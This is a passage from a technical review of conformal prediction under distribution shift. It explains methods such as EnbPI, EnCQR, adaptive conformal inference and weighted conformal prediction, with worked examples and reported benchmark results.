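| 200 | 75% |
| 300 | 83% |
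| 500 | 90% |

On average, the intervals miss about 165 of the first 500 outcomes after the shift, compared with 50 if nothing had changed. For a window of length $w$, the initial run of misses lasts about $\alpha w$ points, and the total number of misses while the window refills is about $\alpha w\,(1+\ln(1/\alpha))$.

Milder shifts don't make such a run of misses certain, but they take as long to recover from fully. In the two-region example, the share of sparse inputs rises from 5% to 60%, and coverage with a constant width drops to 46%. After 136 new points, about 20% of the points in a 500-point window are sparse, which raises coverage to 70%. Coverage reaches 90% only after 500 new points have filled the window.

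A shorter window reacts sooner. With 50 scores, the abrupt shift causes five misses in a row and about 16 in total. But a threshold based on 50 scores is noisy. Even without a shift, its coverage has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a window of 500. A short window also drops scores from conditions that will return, such as last winter's.

### EnbPI

In *Conformal prediction for time series*, Xu and Xie (2020) combined a moving window with an ensemble in a method called ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI).

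1. Draw $B$ bootstrap samples from the $T$ training points and fit a model to each.
2. For each training point, average the predictions of the models that did not train on it, and record the signed error of that average.
3. For a new input, average the predictions again. The interval runs from this average plus a low quantile of the last $T$ errors to the average plus a high quantile. For 90% coverage the two quantiles are 90 percentage points apart, and the method picks the pair that gives the narrowest interval.
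4. When new outcomes arrive, add their errors and drop equally many old ones, without refitting any model.

A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the points, so with 25 models, each point's leave-one-out prediction averages the roughly nine models that weren't trained on it. This gives an out-of-sample error for every training point, so no data have to be set aside for calibration. Averaging also tends to improve the predictions.

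However, EnbPI does not use disagreement among the 25 models to set the interval width, so the width has no epistemic term. Every input gets the same width until the next update.

Its theory replaces exchangeability with two other assumptions. The outcome is a fixed function of the input plus noise, where the noise is independent and identically distributed over the last $T+1$ points, and the model error is at most $\delta_T$ at the new input and, in root mean square, over the past ones. Conditional coverage then differs from the target by at most

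$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(16T)}{T}}+4(L+1)\big(\delta_T^{2/3}+\delta_T\big),$$

where $L$ limits how steeply the noise's cumulative distribution can rise. Weaker versions allow dependent noise, as long as it is stationary and the dependence fades quickly enough. This does not contradict the impossibility result for conditional coverage, because it assumes that the model is close to the truth.

The bound is too loose to be of much use at realistic sample sizes. Its first term alone exceeds 100 percentage points until $T$ reaches about 1,450, and it stays above 10 points until $T$ reaches about 217,000. Xu and Xie call it a worst-case analysis and report much better coverage in practice. The second term matters more under distribution shift because it contains the model error. If new inputs lie where the frozen models are badly wrong, $\delta_T$ is large no matter how many recent errors the window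 holds.

Xu and Xie tested EnbPI on a year of hourly solar radiation in Atlanta, with a 90% target. Using weather features and between 10% and 28% of the data for training, EnbPI covered 87% to 88% of outcomes, while the most similar method, the jackknife+-after-bootstrap, covered 75% to 82%. With only past radiation as input, EnbPI covered 89% to 91% and the jackknife+-after-bootstrap again covered 75% to 82%.

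This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the moving window, because the jackknife+-after-bootstrap is EnbPI with a window that does not move, a random number of models and a different way of combining predictions and errors into an interval. Disagreement among the bootstrap models can affect the width of its intervals, but not of EnbPI's, and its coverage was still 6 to 15 points lower. However, Xu and Xie chose the regression model that gave EnbPI the shortest intervals and did not do the same for the jackknife+-after-bootstrap, so some of the gap may come from the choice of model.

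In another test, Xu and Xie trained on January to March and predicted the rest of the year without updating the errors. Coverage clearly fell, even though they had made the task easier by leaving no data missing. With updates and a quarter of the data missing, EnbPI's coverage at each hour of the day averaged between 85% and 90%. But over 30-day stretches, coverage was much worse around August, which they attribute to a change in the underlying relation.

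Xu and Xie also simulated an abrupt change in the relation between inputs and outputs, using a window of the 100 most recent errors. Coverage was poor until they had collected 60 points after the change and refitted the models. The intervals became much wider before the refit, and they suggest using this widening as an alarm.

*Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) identifies another weakness in EnbPI, whose plain quantile of past errors can be wrong for the next error when successive errors depend on one another. The paper's alternative, SPCI, predicts the next error's quantiles from the preceding errors. On the last 2,000 hours of the solar data, with 80% used for training, EnbPI covered 86% with an average width of 100, and SPCI covered 90% with a width of 71.

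Adding the hour of the day to the inputs made a larger difference. It halved EnbPI's interval width to 50 and raised its coverage to 90%, while SPCI's width fell to 45 at the same coverage. Without the hour, the model had made predictable errors, and recalibration had widened the intervals to cover them. Adding it removed much of that error.

### EnCQR

Within a day, EnbPI's intervals are as wide at midnight as at noon, although solar output is certain at night. In *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Jensen, Bianchi and Anfinsen (2022) replaced EnbPI's point predictions with quantile bands. Their method, EnCQR, cuts the training series into three consecutive blocks and fits a quantile model to each. The two models not trained on a given block provide its out-of-sample band.

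EnCQR keeps a separate window of scores for each end of the band, $\hat q_{\text{lo}}(X_i)-Y_i$ and $Y_i-\hat q_{\text{hi}}(X_i)$, so the two ends can move by different amounts. The printed algorithm takes the 90% quantile at each end, which by itself would allow 10% of outcomes to fall below the band and another 10% above it, but measured coverage was close to 90%.

Jensen and her co-authors tested 11 series of electricity use, solar and wind power, and temperature, with three types of model. Averaged over the 33 combinations, the results were:

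| Method | Coverage | Width as a share of the outcome's range |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile model alone | 80% | 0.27 |
| EnbPI | 92% | 0.41 |
| EnCQR | 91% | 0.34 |

EnCQR's advantage over EnbPI was largest where the noise varied most with the time of day. On solar power with an LSTM, its intervals were 44% narrower than EnbPI's. But the plain quantile LSTM did equally well there, covering 91% of observations with intervals about as wide as EnCQR's.

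The comparison doesn't show what the ensemble contributes, because it includes no single quantile model with a window. EnCQR also averages its three models' quantiles, so the band still reflects noise in the data and does not widen when the models disagree. EnCQR is essentially CQR with a moving threshold and a band averaged over three models.

An ablation of the conformal step shows a larger effect. Without it, the LSTM ensemble covered 52% on one Portuguese customer's electricity series, 55% on a Norwegian industrial user's and 72% on solar power. With it, coverage was 90% on all three. But Jensen and colleagues had tuned the quantile levels on validation data, and the tuned bands for the last two series had targets of only 70% and 80%, so much of their shortfall from 90% was by design. The first band did have a 90% target and fell well short of it.

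EnCQR is only a partial remedy for EnbPI's slow response to abrupt changes, though Schweizer and colleagues write that it fixes the problem. Its band can change width at once because it depends on recent observations, but its models are frozen, like EnbPI's, and its scores enter the window at the same pace.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A window ignores how often its own intervals have failed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use that record directly. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) sets the threshold at the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the scores and changes $\alpha_t$ after each outcome:

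$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a 90% target and the paper's step size of $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

Combining this update with a window shortens the delay. In the earlier example with 500 scores, the threshold reaches the new scores after 16 misses instead of 50, because $\alpha_t$ has by then fallen from 0.1 to 0.028.

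The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After $T$ steps,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \text{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The right-hand side is small for large $T$ if $\alpha_t$ stays within fixed limits, and it does. When $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the method returns the whole number line, which cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises. When it is above 1, the method returns an empty set, which always misses, so $\alpha_t$ falls. Since each step is smaller than $\gamma$, $\alpha_t$ never leaves the range from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$, and

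$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The argument doesn't depend on the data or the model, so the bound holds for any sequence, even one that an adversary picks. With $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, the right-hand side is $181/T$, so the observed coverage could still be up to 18 percentage points from the target after 1,000 outcomes and up to 1.8 points after 10,000.

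The same generality makes the guarantee weak. Suppose the analyst never refreshes the calibration scores, and after a shift every new score is larger than all of them. ACI misses 23 times in a row, which makes $\alpha_t$ negative and the interval infinite. Hits then raise $\alpha_t$ back to zero, the interval becomes finite, and it misses again. From then on, nine of every ten intervals are infinite and the tenth misses, so long-run coverage is exactly 90% even though none of the intervals is useful.

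Coverage can also drop after a calm period. If that period produces 400 hits in a row, $\alpha_t$ climbs from 0.1 to 0.3, and when the turbulence returns, the next interval uses only the 70% quantile. The bound permits this because it limits only the total number of misses, regardless of when they occur. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream.

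A larger step size shortens the bad stretches but makes the interval widths erratic. With $\gamma=0.05$, three misses can turn a 90% interval into an infinite one. Gibbs and Candès bound the typical error at a single time step for data that switch between hidden states. The best $\gamma$ in that bound is proportional to the square root of the speed at which the ideal $\alpha_t$ moves, and the user doesn't know that speed. Even if nothing shifts, the bound with $\gamma=0.005$ allows a typical coverage error of five percentage points in the ideal case, because $\alpha_t$ keeps reacting to chance misses.

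Gibbs and Candès also compared ACI with a plain window on stock volatility. Both methods refitted the forecasting model daily and used scores from the last 1,250 trading days, but only ACI adjusted $\alpha_t$. On four stocks, ACI's coverage over two-year stretches varied no more than independent coin flips would. The plain window's coverage strayed far from 90%, and it failed on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With 1,250 scores, its delay after an abrupt shift can be 125 trading days, or half a year. Gibbs and Candès picked these four stocks from 12 because the plain window clearly failed on them, so the results exaggerate how often it fails.

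ACI's coverage still depended on the choice of score. It swung much more widely when the score was the plain error rather than the error divided by the predicted volatility. ACI works best if the ideal $\alpha_t$ changes slowly, and a score that already adapts to changing conditions helps keep $\alpha_t$ steady.

They also applied ACI to CQR intervals for county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, with counties reporting in order of time zone. Fixed intervals lost coverage each time reporting moved to a new time zone, while ACI's coverage stayed near 90%. In Xu and Xie's solar tests with weather features, ACI covered 84% with the smallest training set and 90% with the largest. With the largest set, ACI's intervals were about 24% wider than EnbPI's, which covered 88%.

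### Newer methods

Recent work addresses the two weaknesses of a global threshold: it reacts late, and it is the same everywhere.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) deals with late reactions by detecting the change. Its method tracks the accumulated gap between actual and target coverage for a fixed threshold and raises an alarm when the gap passes a set limit. The expected gap is zero before a change point and grows linearly afterwards. A variant based on the largest deviation also detects smooth, oscillating drifts. In the delay example, detection could be quick, because five misses in a row have a probability of 1 in 100,000 if misses are independent and occur 10% of the time. A user who then discarded the old scores would need nine new ones for a finite 90% interval, far fewer than the 50 that the sliding window needs before it reacts.

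*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much cumulative error the long-run coverage requirement adds, and compares ACI with a truncated form of split conformal prediction that meets the same requirement.

Other successors remove the need to choose $\gamma$ by running ACI with several step sizes and combining the results.

Lai and Raskutti (2026), in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, address the second weakness. They point out that ACI's intervals can be too wide for easy inputs and too narrow for difficult ones at the same time. Their method, OLCP, weights each score in the window by how close its input is to the new one, takes the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the weighted scores, and then updates $\alpha_t$ much as ACI does. An 85-year-old's interval would depend mostly on the errors for other patients in their eighties. In the two-region example, OLCP would give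 90% coverage in both regions if each had enough local scores.

However, OLCP needs past outcomes at similar inputs. An earlier localized method, for exchangeable data, gives part of the weight to the new point and treats its score as infinite, so an isolated input tends to get a very wide interval. OLCP puts all the weight on past points. If the nearest patient in the window is 70, the 85-year-old gets an interval based on the errors of patients around 70, with no extra width for the age gap.

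Keeping the intervals finite gives up part of ACI's guarantee, because a method that never returns an infinite interval cannot guarantee coverage for every sequence. Lai and Raskutti keep $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 so that the intervals stay finite. When a miss would push $\alpha_t$ below 0, they cut it off at 0, and the long-run miss rate is guaranteed to stay within the target only if these cuts become negligible over time.

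Another open choice is how local to make the weights, because narrow neighbourhoods are noisy and broad ones hardly differ from a global window. OLCP-Hedge runs several versions side by side and favours those with narrow intervals, with a penalty for excess misses. Its theorem assumes that some fixed mixture of the versions keeps the miss rate within the target at every single step. Including a very cautious version satisfies this assumption but may widen the intervals. In simulations and on real data, Lai and Raskutti got narrower intervals than earlier online methods did, with long-run coverage on target.

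### Late outcomes and frozen models

All these methods adjust their intervals only from observed outcomes. If the clinic measures a drug's effect after three months and treats 20 patients a week, about 260 patients receive intervals before the first outcome arrives. The window adds further delay. Xu and Xie note that coverage worsens as the batches between updates grow, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed and batched outcomes as an open problem.

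A frozen model is a more lasting limitation. In the earlier example of the altered drug, the model still predicts a fall of 12 mmHg when the true average is 6. Once the window has refilled, the absolute-error score gives a threshold of 9.8, so the interval runs from 2.2 to 21.8 mmHg. This restores 90% coverage, but only 2% of outcomes lie in the upper half of the interval. A refitted model would give an interval from 1.1 to 10.9 mmHg, which is half as wide.

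EnbPI can shift its interval as well as resize it, because Xu and Xie use signed errors. When the window is full of errors around −6, both ends move down, and the interval is the same as the refitted model's. The usual description of EnbPI misses this. Schweizer and colleagues, for example, write that it updates only the width, while the centre stays tied to the frozen ensemble.

This works only if the error is the same for everyone. Suppose instead that the altered drug has half the effect, and that the model predicted 6 mmHg for half the patients and 18 mmHg for the rest. The errors now centre on −3 and −9 mmHg, and the signed window gives intervals 13.7 mmHg wide when 9.9 mmHg would be enough. Jensen and colleagues expect such problems to grow with time. They say a small window can preserve coverage as a series changes, but the intervals become inflated.

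Gibbs and Candès therefore recommend refitting the model with the latest data at each step, as they did in their experiments. A large neural network may take too much compute to refit often.

### What an ensemble and a window add to each other

If the score includes an ensemble's disagreement among its members, the interval can widen before any outcome arrives. Once outcomes arrive, a moving window can correct the overall scale of that disagreement. The two-region example shows both effects. In the table, the analyst scales the sparse region's intervals by an estimate of the error size. The correct value is 3.16, and a value of 1 means constant width.

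| Scale in sparse region | Coverage right after the shift | Half-widths after the window refills (familiar, sparse) | Coverage by then (familiar, sparse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 3.97, 3.97 | over 99.9%, 83% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 2.66, 3.99 | 99%, 84% |
| 3.16 | 95% | 1.43, 4.52 | 85%, 94% |

Once the window has refilled, overall coverage is 90% in every row, even when the estimate is half the correct size. Lawal and colleagues proposed this correction for ensembles that rank errors well but widen too little. The window does not fix the ranking. With constant widths, it reaches 90% by making the familiar region's intervals far too wide, and the average interval is about a fifth wider than with the correct scale.

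The experiments also suggest that both the window and the epistemic term are needed, though none of them switches the two on and off separately. The solar comparison suggests that bootstrap disagreement is not enough without a window. In the pedestrian counts, every model had a window, but quantile regression missed the target while scaling by an ensemble's spread reached it, which suggests that a window alone is not enough. The epistemic estimate must also track the errors as conditions change, which the dropout spread failed to do on M4 Weekly.

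## What can be done before any outcomes arrive?

Until outcomes arrive, the analyst has only the old calibration set and the inputs of the new cases. These are enough to correct the threshold for a covariate shift and to identify inputs for which no finite interval is justified, but not to protect against a conditional shift.

### Weighting the calibration scores

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proposed giving more weight to calibration points that resemble the new cases. The weight is the likelihood ratio $w(x)$ from earlier, which is how common an input is among new cases divided by how common it is in the calibration population. In the two-region example, it is 12 for sparse inputs and 0.42 for familiar ones.

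For a new input $x$, each calibration score gets a share of the total weight, and so does the new point:

$$p_i=\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j)+w(x)},\qquad p_{\text{new}}=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j)+w(x)}.$$

The new point's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The threshold is the smallest value for which the scores at or below it carry at least $1-\alpha$ of the weight.

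The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose we know all $n+1$ patients and their outcomes but not which patient is the new one. Each is equally likely to be the new one if there is no shift, but under a covariate shift the probability for patient $i$ is proportional to $w(X_i)$. The new score is then a random draw from the weighted scores, so it lies at or below their weighted 90% quantile with probability at least 90%. We don't know the new score in practice, but replacing it with infinity cannot lower the threshold, so coverage is still at least 90%.

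With a large calibration set, weighting immediately sets the threshold in the two-region example to 3.97, which a moving window reaches only after it has refilled with new outcomes. Overall coverage returns to 90%, but coverage in the sparse region is again only 83%. Weighting can replace the window's correction for a covariate shift, but not an epistemic term in the score.

The analyst rarely knows $w$, but can estimate it without outcomes. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$ of being new, the estimate of $w(x)$ is $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$, up to a constant factor that cancels in the formulas above.

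One test of weighted conformal intervals used 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with the test data resampled to create a known covariate shift. With a 90% target, unweighted intervals covered 82.2% of outcomes on average, and intervals with the exact weights covered 90.8%. Weights estimated by logistic regression and by a random forest both gave 91.0%. However, the data had only five inputs, and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forest sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1 that a point came from the new data, which makes the weight infinite, so its probabilities were limited to between 0.01 and 0.99.

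Barber and colleagues point out that correct coverage requires a true covariate shift and a ratio that is known or well approximated, and that approximating it is difficult with many inputs. The task is easier if only the age mix of the clinic's patients has changed, and patients of each age are otherwise like earlier patients of that age, because the ratio then depends on age alone.

### When the interval becomes infinite

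If the new point's own share of the weight exceeds $\alpha$, the calibration scores together carry less than $1-\alpha$. No finite threshold then reaches the required level, and the method abstains by returning the whole number line. This happens when

$$w(x)>\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j).$$

With equal weights and a 90% target, the condition holds for eight calibration points but not for nine, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.

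Suppose the clinic has 100 calibration patients, five of them from the sparse region. Their weights add up to $5\times 12+95\times 0.42\approx 100$. A new patient from the sparse region has a weight of 12, which is 12/112 or 10.7% of the total, so the interval is infinite and the clinic gets no usable interval for the 60% of new patients who come from that region. Replacing one familiar calibration patient with a sparse one would reduce the share to 9.7% and make the interval finite, but its width would then depend on the single largest score from the sparse region.

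The effective sample size describes how much calibration data remains after weighting:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single point dominates. The clinic's 100 patients have an effective sample size of about 14, and 1,000 patients with the same mix would have about 136. In the aerofoil data, coverage varied more from run to run with weighting than without it. Tibshirani and colleagues reproduced this extra variation by running the unweighted method on unshifted data with a calibration set reduced to the effective sample size.

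The effective sample size leaves out the new point's own weight, so it can be high even when a new input lies far outside the calibration data. For example, if every calibration patient is under 70, their weights may all be small and similar, which gives a high effective sample size even though an 85-year-old's weight is very large.

### An audit of weighted CQR

Lawal and colleagues included weighted CQR in their benchmark of seven engineering datasets under no shift, soft shift and hard shift. They estimated the weights with logistic regression and aimed for 95% coverage, so the method abstained whenever a new point carried more than 5% of the weight. Their table gives coverage only for points that received a finite interval.

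| Dataset | Effective size, soft shift | Abstained, soft shift | Coverage, soft shift | Effective size, hard shift | Abstained, hard shift | Coverage, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Heating load | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | none answered |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | none answered |
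| Naval | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | none answered |
| Engines | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air-quality sensor | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under hard shift, weighted CQR abstained on 85% of points on average, and on 98% for the first five datasets, where the models had to extrapolate. Abstaining is appropriate there because the calibration data contain no prediction errors from the new region.

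Even the few finite intervals that weighted CQR gives can still miss the outcome. On the concrete data, it gave finite intervals for about eight specimens per run, and these covered 67% of outcomes. All of these specimens were older than any in the calibration set, so their true likelihood ratio is infinite. A fitted classifier always estimates a finite ratio, and for these specimens the estimate was small enough to produce a finite interval.

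Under soft shift, the correct weights exist and are finite, yet weighted CQR still abstained often on the small datasets because their effective samples were small. Lawal and colleagues ruled out poor weight estimates as the cause by using the exact weights, which they knew for six datasets because they had created the shift themselves. Abstention rose slightly, from 26% to 28%. Most of the increase came from the concrete data, where the effective sample size was 28 with the exact weights and 38 with the estimated ones. The estimated weights were probably less extreme because the classifier was regularised, which pulls its probabilities towards the middle.

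On the same six datasets, ordinary CQR covered 91% of outcomes on average and 83% in its worst subgroup, while weighted CQR covered 95% on average and 92% in its worst subgroup. Unlike ordinary CQR, weighted CQR did not have to produce an interval for every case, so some of this improvement may come from leaving out difficult ones.

### Why weights cannot correct a conditional shift

Weighting makes the calibration inputs resemble the new inputs, but each calibration patient keeps the outcome observed under the old conditions. With perfect weights, the calibration data behave like draws from

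$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\,P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x).$$

If the outcome's distribution at a given input has changed, the reweighted calibration data still represent the wrong population. In the earlier example of the altered drug, the clinic sees the same mix of patients as before, so every weight is 1 and coverage stays at 36%.

A conditional shift does not trigger abstention either, because the inputs overlap and the weights are moderate. Weighted CQR gave finite intervals for 63% of the engine records and 32% of the winter sensor records, and covered at least 95% of both. Lawal and colleagues stress that nothing guaranteed this result. A larger change in the relation between inputs and outcomes could have made the intervals wrong without changing the weights.

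### Correcting only where the inputs overlap

Classifier-based weights can become extreme when few calibration points resemble the new cases. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) instead uses kernel mean matching, which directly chooses weights between 0 and a fixed limit to make the weighted calibration inputs match the new ones as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference between the two groups' averages over a class of smooth functions.

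Their bound on the coverage error shows what the limit on the weights is for. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

$$c\,\mathrm{MMD}+2\varepsilon+\Big(5+\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\delta}\Big)\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where $c$ and $\varepsilon$ depend on how smoothly the distribution of the scores varies with the input. Extreme weights may reduce the first term, but they shrink the effective sample and increase the last one. The bound is too loose to predict coverage. With $\delta=5\%$, the last term alone stays above 10 percentage points until the effective sample size reaches about 3,900.

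A selective version also gives each new input a selection weight between 0 and 1, chosen jointly with the calibration weights. It leaves inputs with low selection weights without an answer, then repeats the matching on the rest.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested both versions on five tasks in which a classifier predicts a property of a molecule, such as toxicity. The test molecules were the 15% least typical of each dataset. Averaged over the tasks and over target levels from 50% to 90%, the gap between target and actual coverage was 24 percentage points without weights, 18 with logistic regression weights, 11 with kernel mean matching and 6 with the selective version. On the HIV activity task, logistic regression weights increased the gap from 19 points to 30.

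The selective version made predictions for only half of the test molecules, so its result is not directly comparable with the others. Its gap was still 21 points in predicting entry into the brain.

Weighted conformal prediction abstains when a new point's weight is too large for the calibration data. The selective version instead keeps a share of inputs that the user sets in advance, which was half of the molecules in these experiments. With that setting, it would still produce answers for half of the new inputs even if all of them lay outside the calibration range. Its threshold also leaves out the new point's own weight, so an accepted case never gets an infinite set of scores.

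### Allowing for errors in the weights

In *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, Jonkers and Ziegel (2026) keep the estimated weights but allow for errors in them. They assume that each true weight lies within a range around its estimate and use the least favourable combination of weights within those ranges.

For example, suppose 90% of the estimated weight lies on scores up to some value, and each weight could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.25. In the worst case, the true share is

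$$\frac{0.9/1.25}{0.9/1.25+0.1\times 1.25}\approx 85\%.$$

To be sure of 90%, the analyst would have to use the 93.4% quantile of the estimated weights.

Jonkers and Ziegel apply this idea to conformal predictive systems, which return a lower and an upper curve for the outcome's cumulative distribution. If the ranges contain all the true weights with 95% probability, the band between the curves contains a calibrated distribution with at least that probability. The band widens when there is little calibration data, when the new input has a large weight, or when the weights are uncertain. Its width therefore reflects a form of epistemic uncertainty that comes from calibration and does not require an ensemble.

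One simulation of covariate shift with five inputs compared three types of predictive system, with a 90% target. Coverage was 83% to 88% without weights, 91% to 94% with estimated weights, and 95% to 97% with the ranges. The estimated weights did about as well as the exact ones, so the ranges' extra width was unnecessary for average coverage in this simulation. The simulation does not show how much the ranges help when the weights are badly wrong. The ranges came from a fitted model of the shift, and their guarantee holds only in large samples.

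In some applications the user causes the shift, so the weights are nearly known. Jonkers and Ziegel use the example of virus shells for gene therapy, where designers choose how often each genetic sequence appears in a new library. Weighting brought coverage close to 90% or slightly above. Under the strongest shift, the effective sample size fell sharply and the bands became much wider, even with 10,000 calibration points.

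### A small labelled sample

Sometimes an analyst can obtain outcomes for a small sample even when routine outcomes arrive late or never. A clinic might follow up 200 patients after moving to its new district. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses such a sample without assuming any particular kind of shift, so the method can also handle a conditional shift that has already happened.

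One part of the labelled sample trains an audit model to predict whether the old classifier will be right about a given case, and the other part sets the threshold. Because the calibration data now come from the new population, the usual marginal guarantee applies even if the audit model is poor.

The audit model is meant to produce larger prediction sets for cases where the old classifier fails. With two labels, one version converts the audit model's output directly into label probabilities. If the old classifier predicts a tumour and the audit model gives a 70% chance that this is right, the new probabilities are 70% for a tumour and 30% for no tumour. Another version groups cases by audit score and calibrates so that coverage holds within each group. Like EPICSCORE, this approach models the errors, but it uses errors from the new population.

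Zhou and colleagues used 200 to 5,000 labelled cases in simulations and 200 to 2,000 on images. In one test, 90% of the tissue images came from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another hospital. All methods reached 90% coverage overall because they were calibrated on the new mixture, but ordinary conformal prediction covered too few of the cases on which the old classifier was unreliable. The audited versions covered more of these cases, with sets of similar average size. Retraining the classifier on the small sample produced larger sets that distinguished less well between easy and hard cases.

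The method works only for classification so far, and splitting a small sample leaves little data for the audit model. The method also cannot run without labels from the new population.

### A warning sign in the model

Lee proposes a check that requires no data from the new population. It uses SHAP values, which divide a classifier's prediction into contributions from its input features. If $\phi_j$ is the average absolute contribution of feature $j$, the warning sign is the top feature's share of the total,

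$$C=\frac{\max_j \phi_j}{\sum_j \phi_j}.$$

A classifier that depends mainly on one feature can lose coverage if that feature changes. In two of the supply-chain tasks that lost more than 70 points of coverage during the pandemic, the main feature was a sales document's identification number. Only about 2% of its values appeared in both the training and test data.

The rank correlation between $C$ and lost coverage was 0.83 across the eight supply-chain tasks and 0.85 after adding eight tasks from other fields. A cut-off of 40% flagged six of the 16 tasks, and five of those lost more than 15 percentage points of coverage. The sixth had a share of 43% but lost only 0.1 points. The cut-off missed one task, on network intrusions, which had a share of 21% and lost about 16 points on average.

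This evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. Lee derived the cut-off from the eight supply-chain tasks, and four of the eight added datasets had no real shift. Coverage would have held on those four however much the classifier depended on one feature, but they count as successes for the check. The correlation on the supply-chain tasks also varied by model, from 0.83 for one implementation of boosted trees to 0.55 for another, 0.43 for neural networks and 0.30 for random forests. Lee presents the cut-off as exploratory. Its use for regression intervals is untested, and a low share does not guarantee that a model will keep its coverage.

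### The cost of abstaining

Abstention prevents a user from relying on an interval that the data cannot support, but someone still has to make the decision. In these cases, Lawal and colleagues suggest a conservative default, an extra engineering margin, a human review or a new measurement. They recommend reporting a method's abstention rate alongside its coverage, because each abstention adds an operational burden.

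Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how often a finite interval would miss. In the extrapolation tests, methods that never abstained missed 54% of outcomes on average. If a review settles the case, abstaining is therefore worthwhile when a review costs less than about half as much as a miss. Under soft shift, ordinary CQR missed 9% on average, so a review would have to cost less than about a tenth as much as a miss. The break-even point is higher if the method abstains mainly on cases that CQR would have missed, but with small calibration sets it also abstains because data are scarce.

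An infinite interval also discards information that a model with a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty could provide. On the heating-load data under hard shift, weighted CQR gave only infinite intervals, while the conformal Gaussian process's intervals covered 72% of outcomes. An engineer might prefer the latter as a rough guide, though 72% is far below the nominal 95%, and nobody could have known the figure before the outcomes arrived.

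Lawal and colleagues see room for methods that give up a controlled amount of coverage in exchange for fewer abstentions when the effective sample is small. They argue that a guarantee under extrapolation has to come from information outside the old data. Physical knowledge is one possible source. For example, an engineer who knows that heating load rises with glazing can rule out the flat predictions that tree models make beyond their training range, without waiting for new outcomes.
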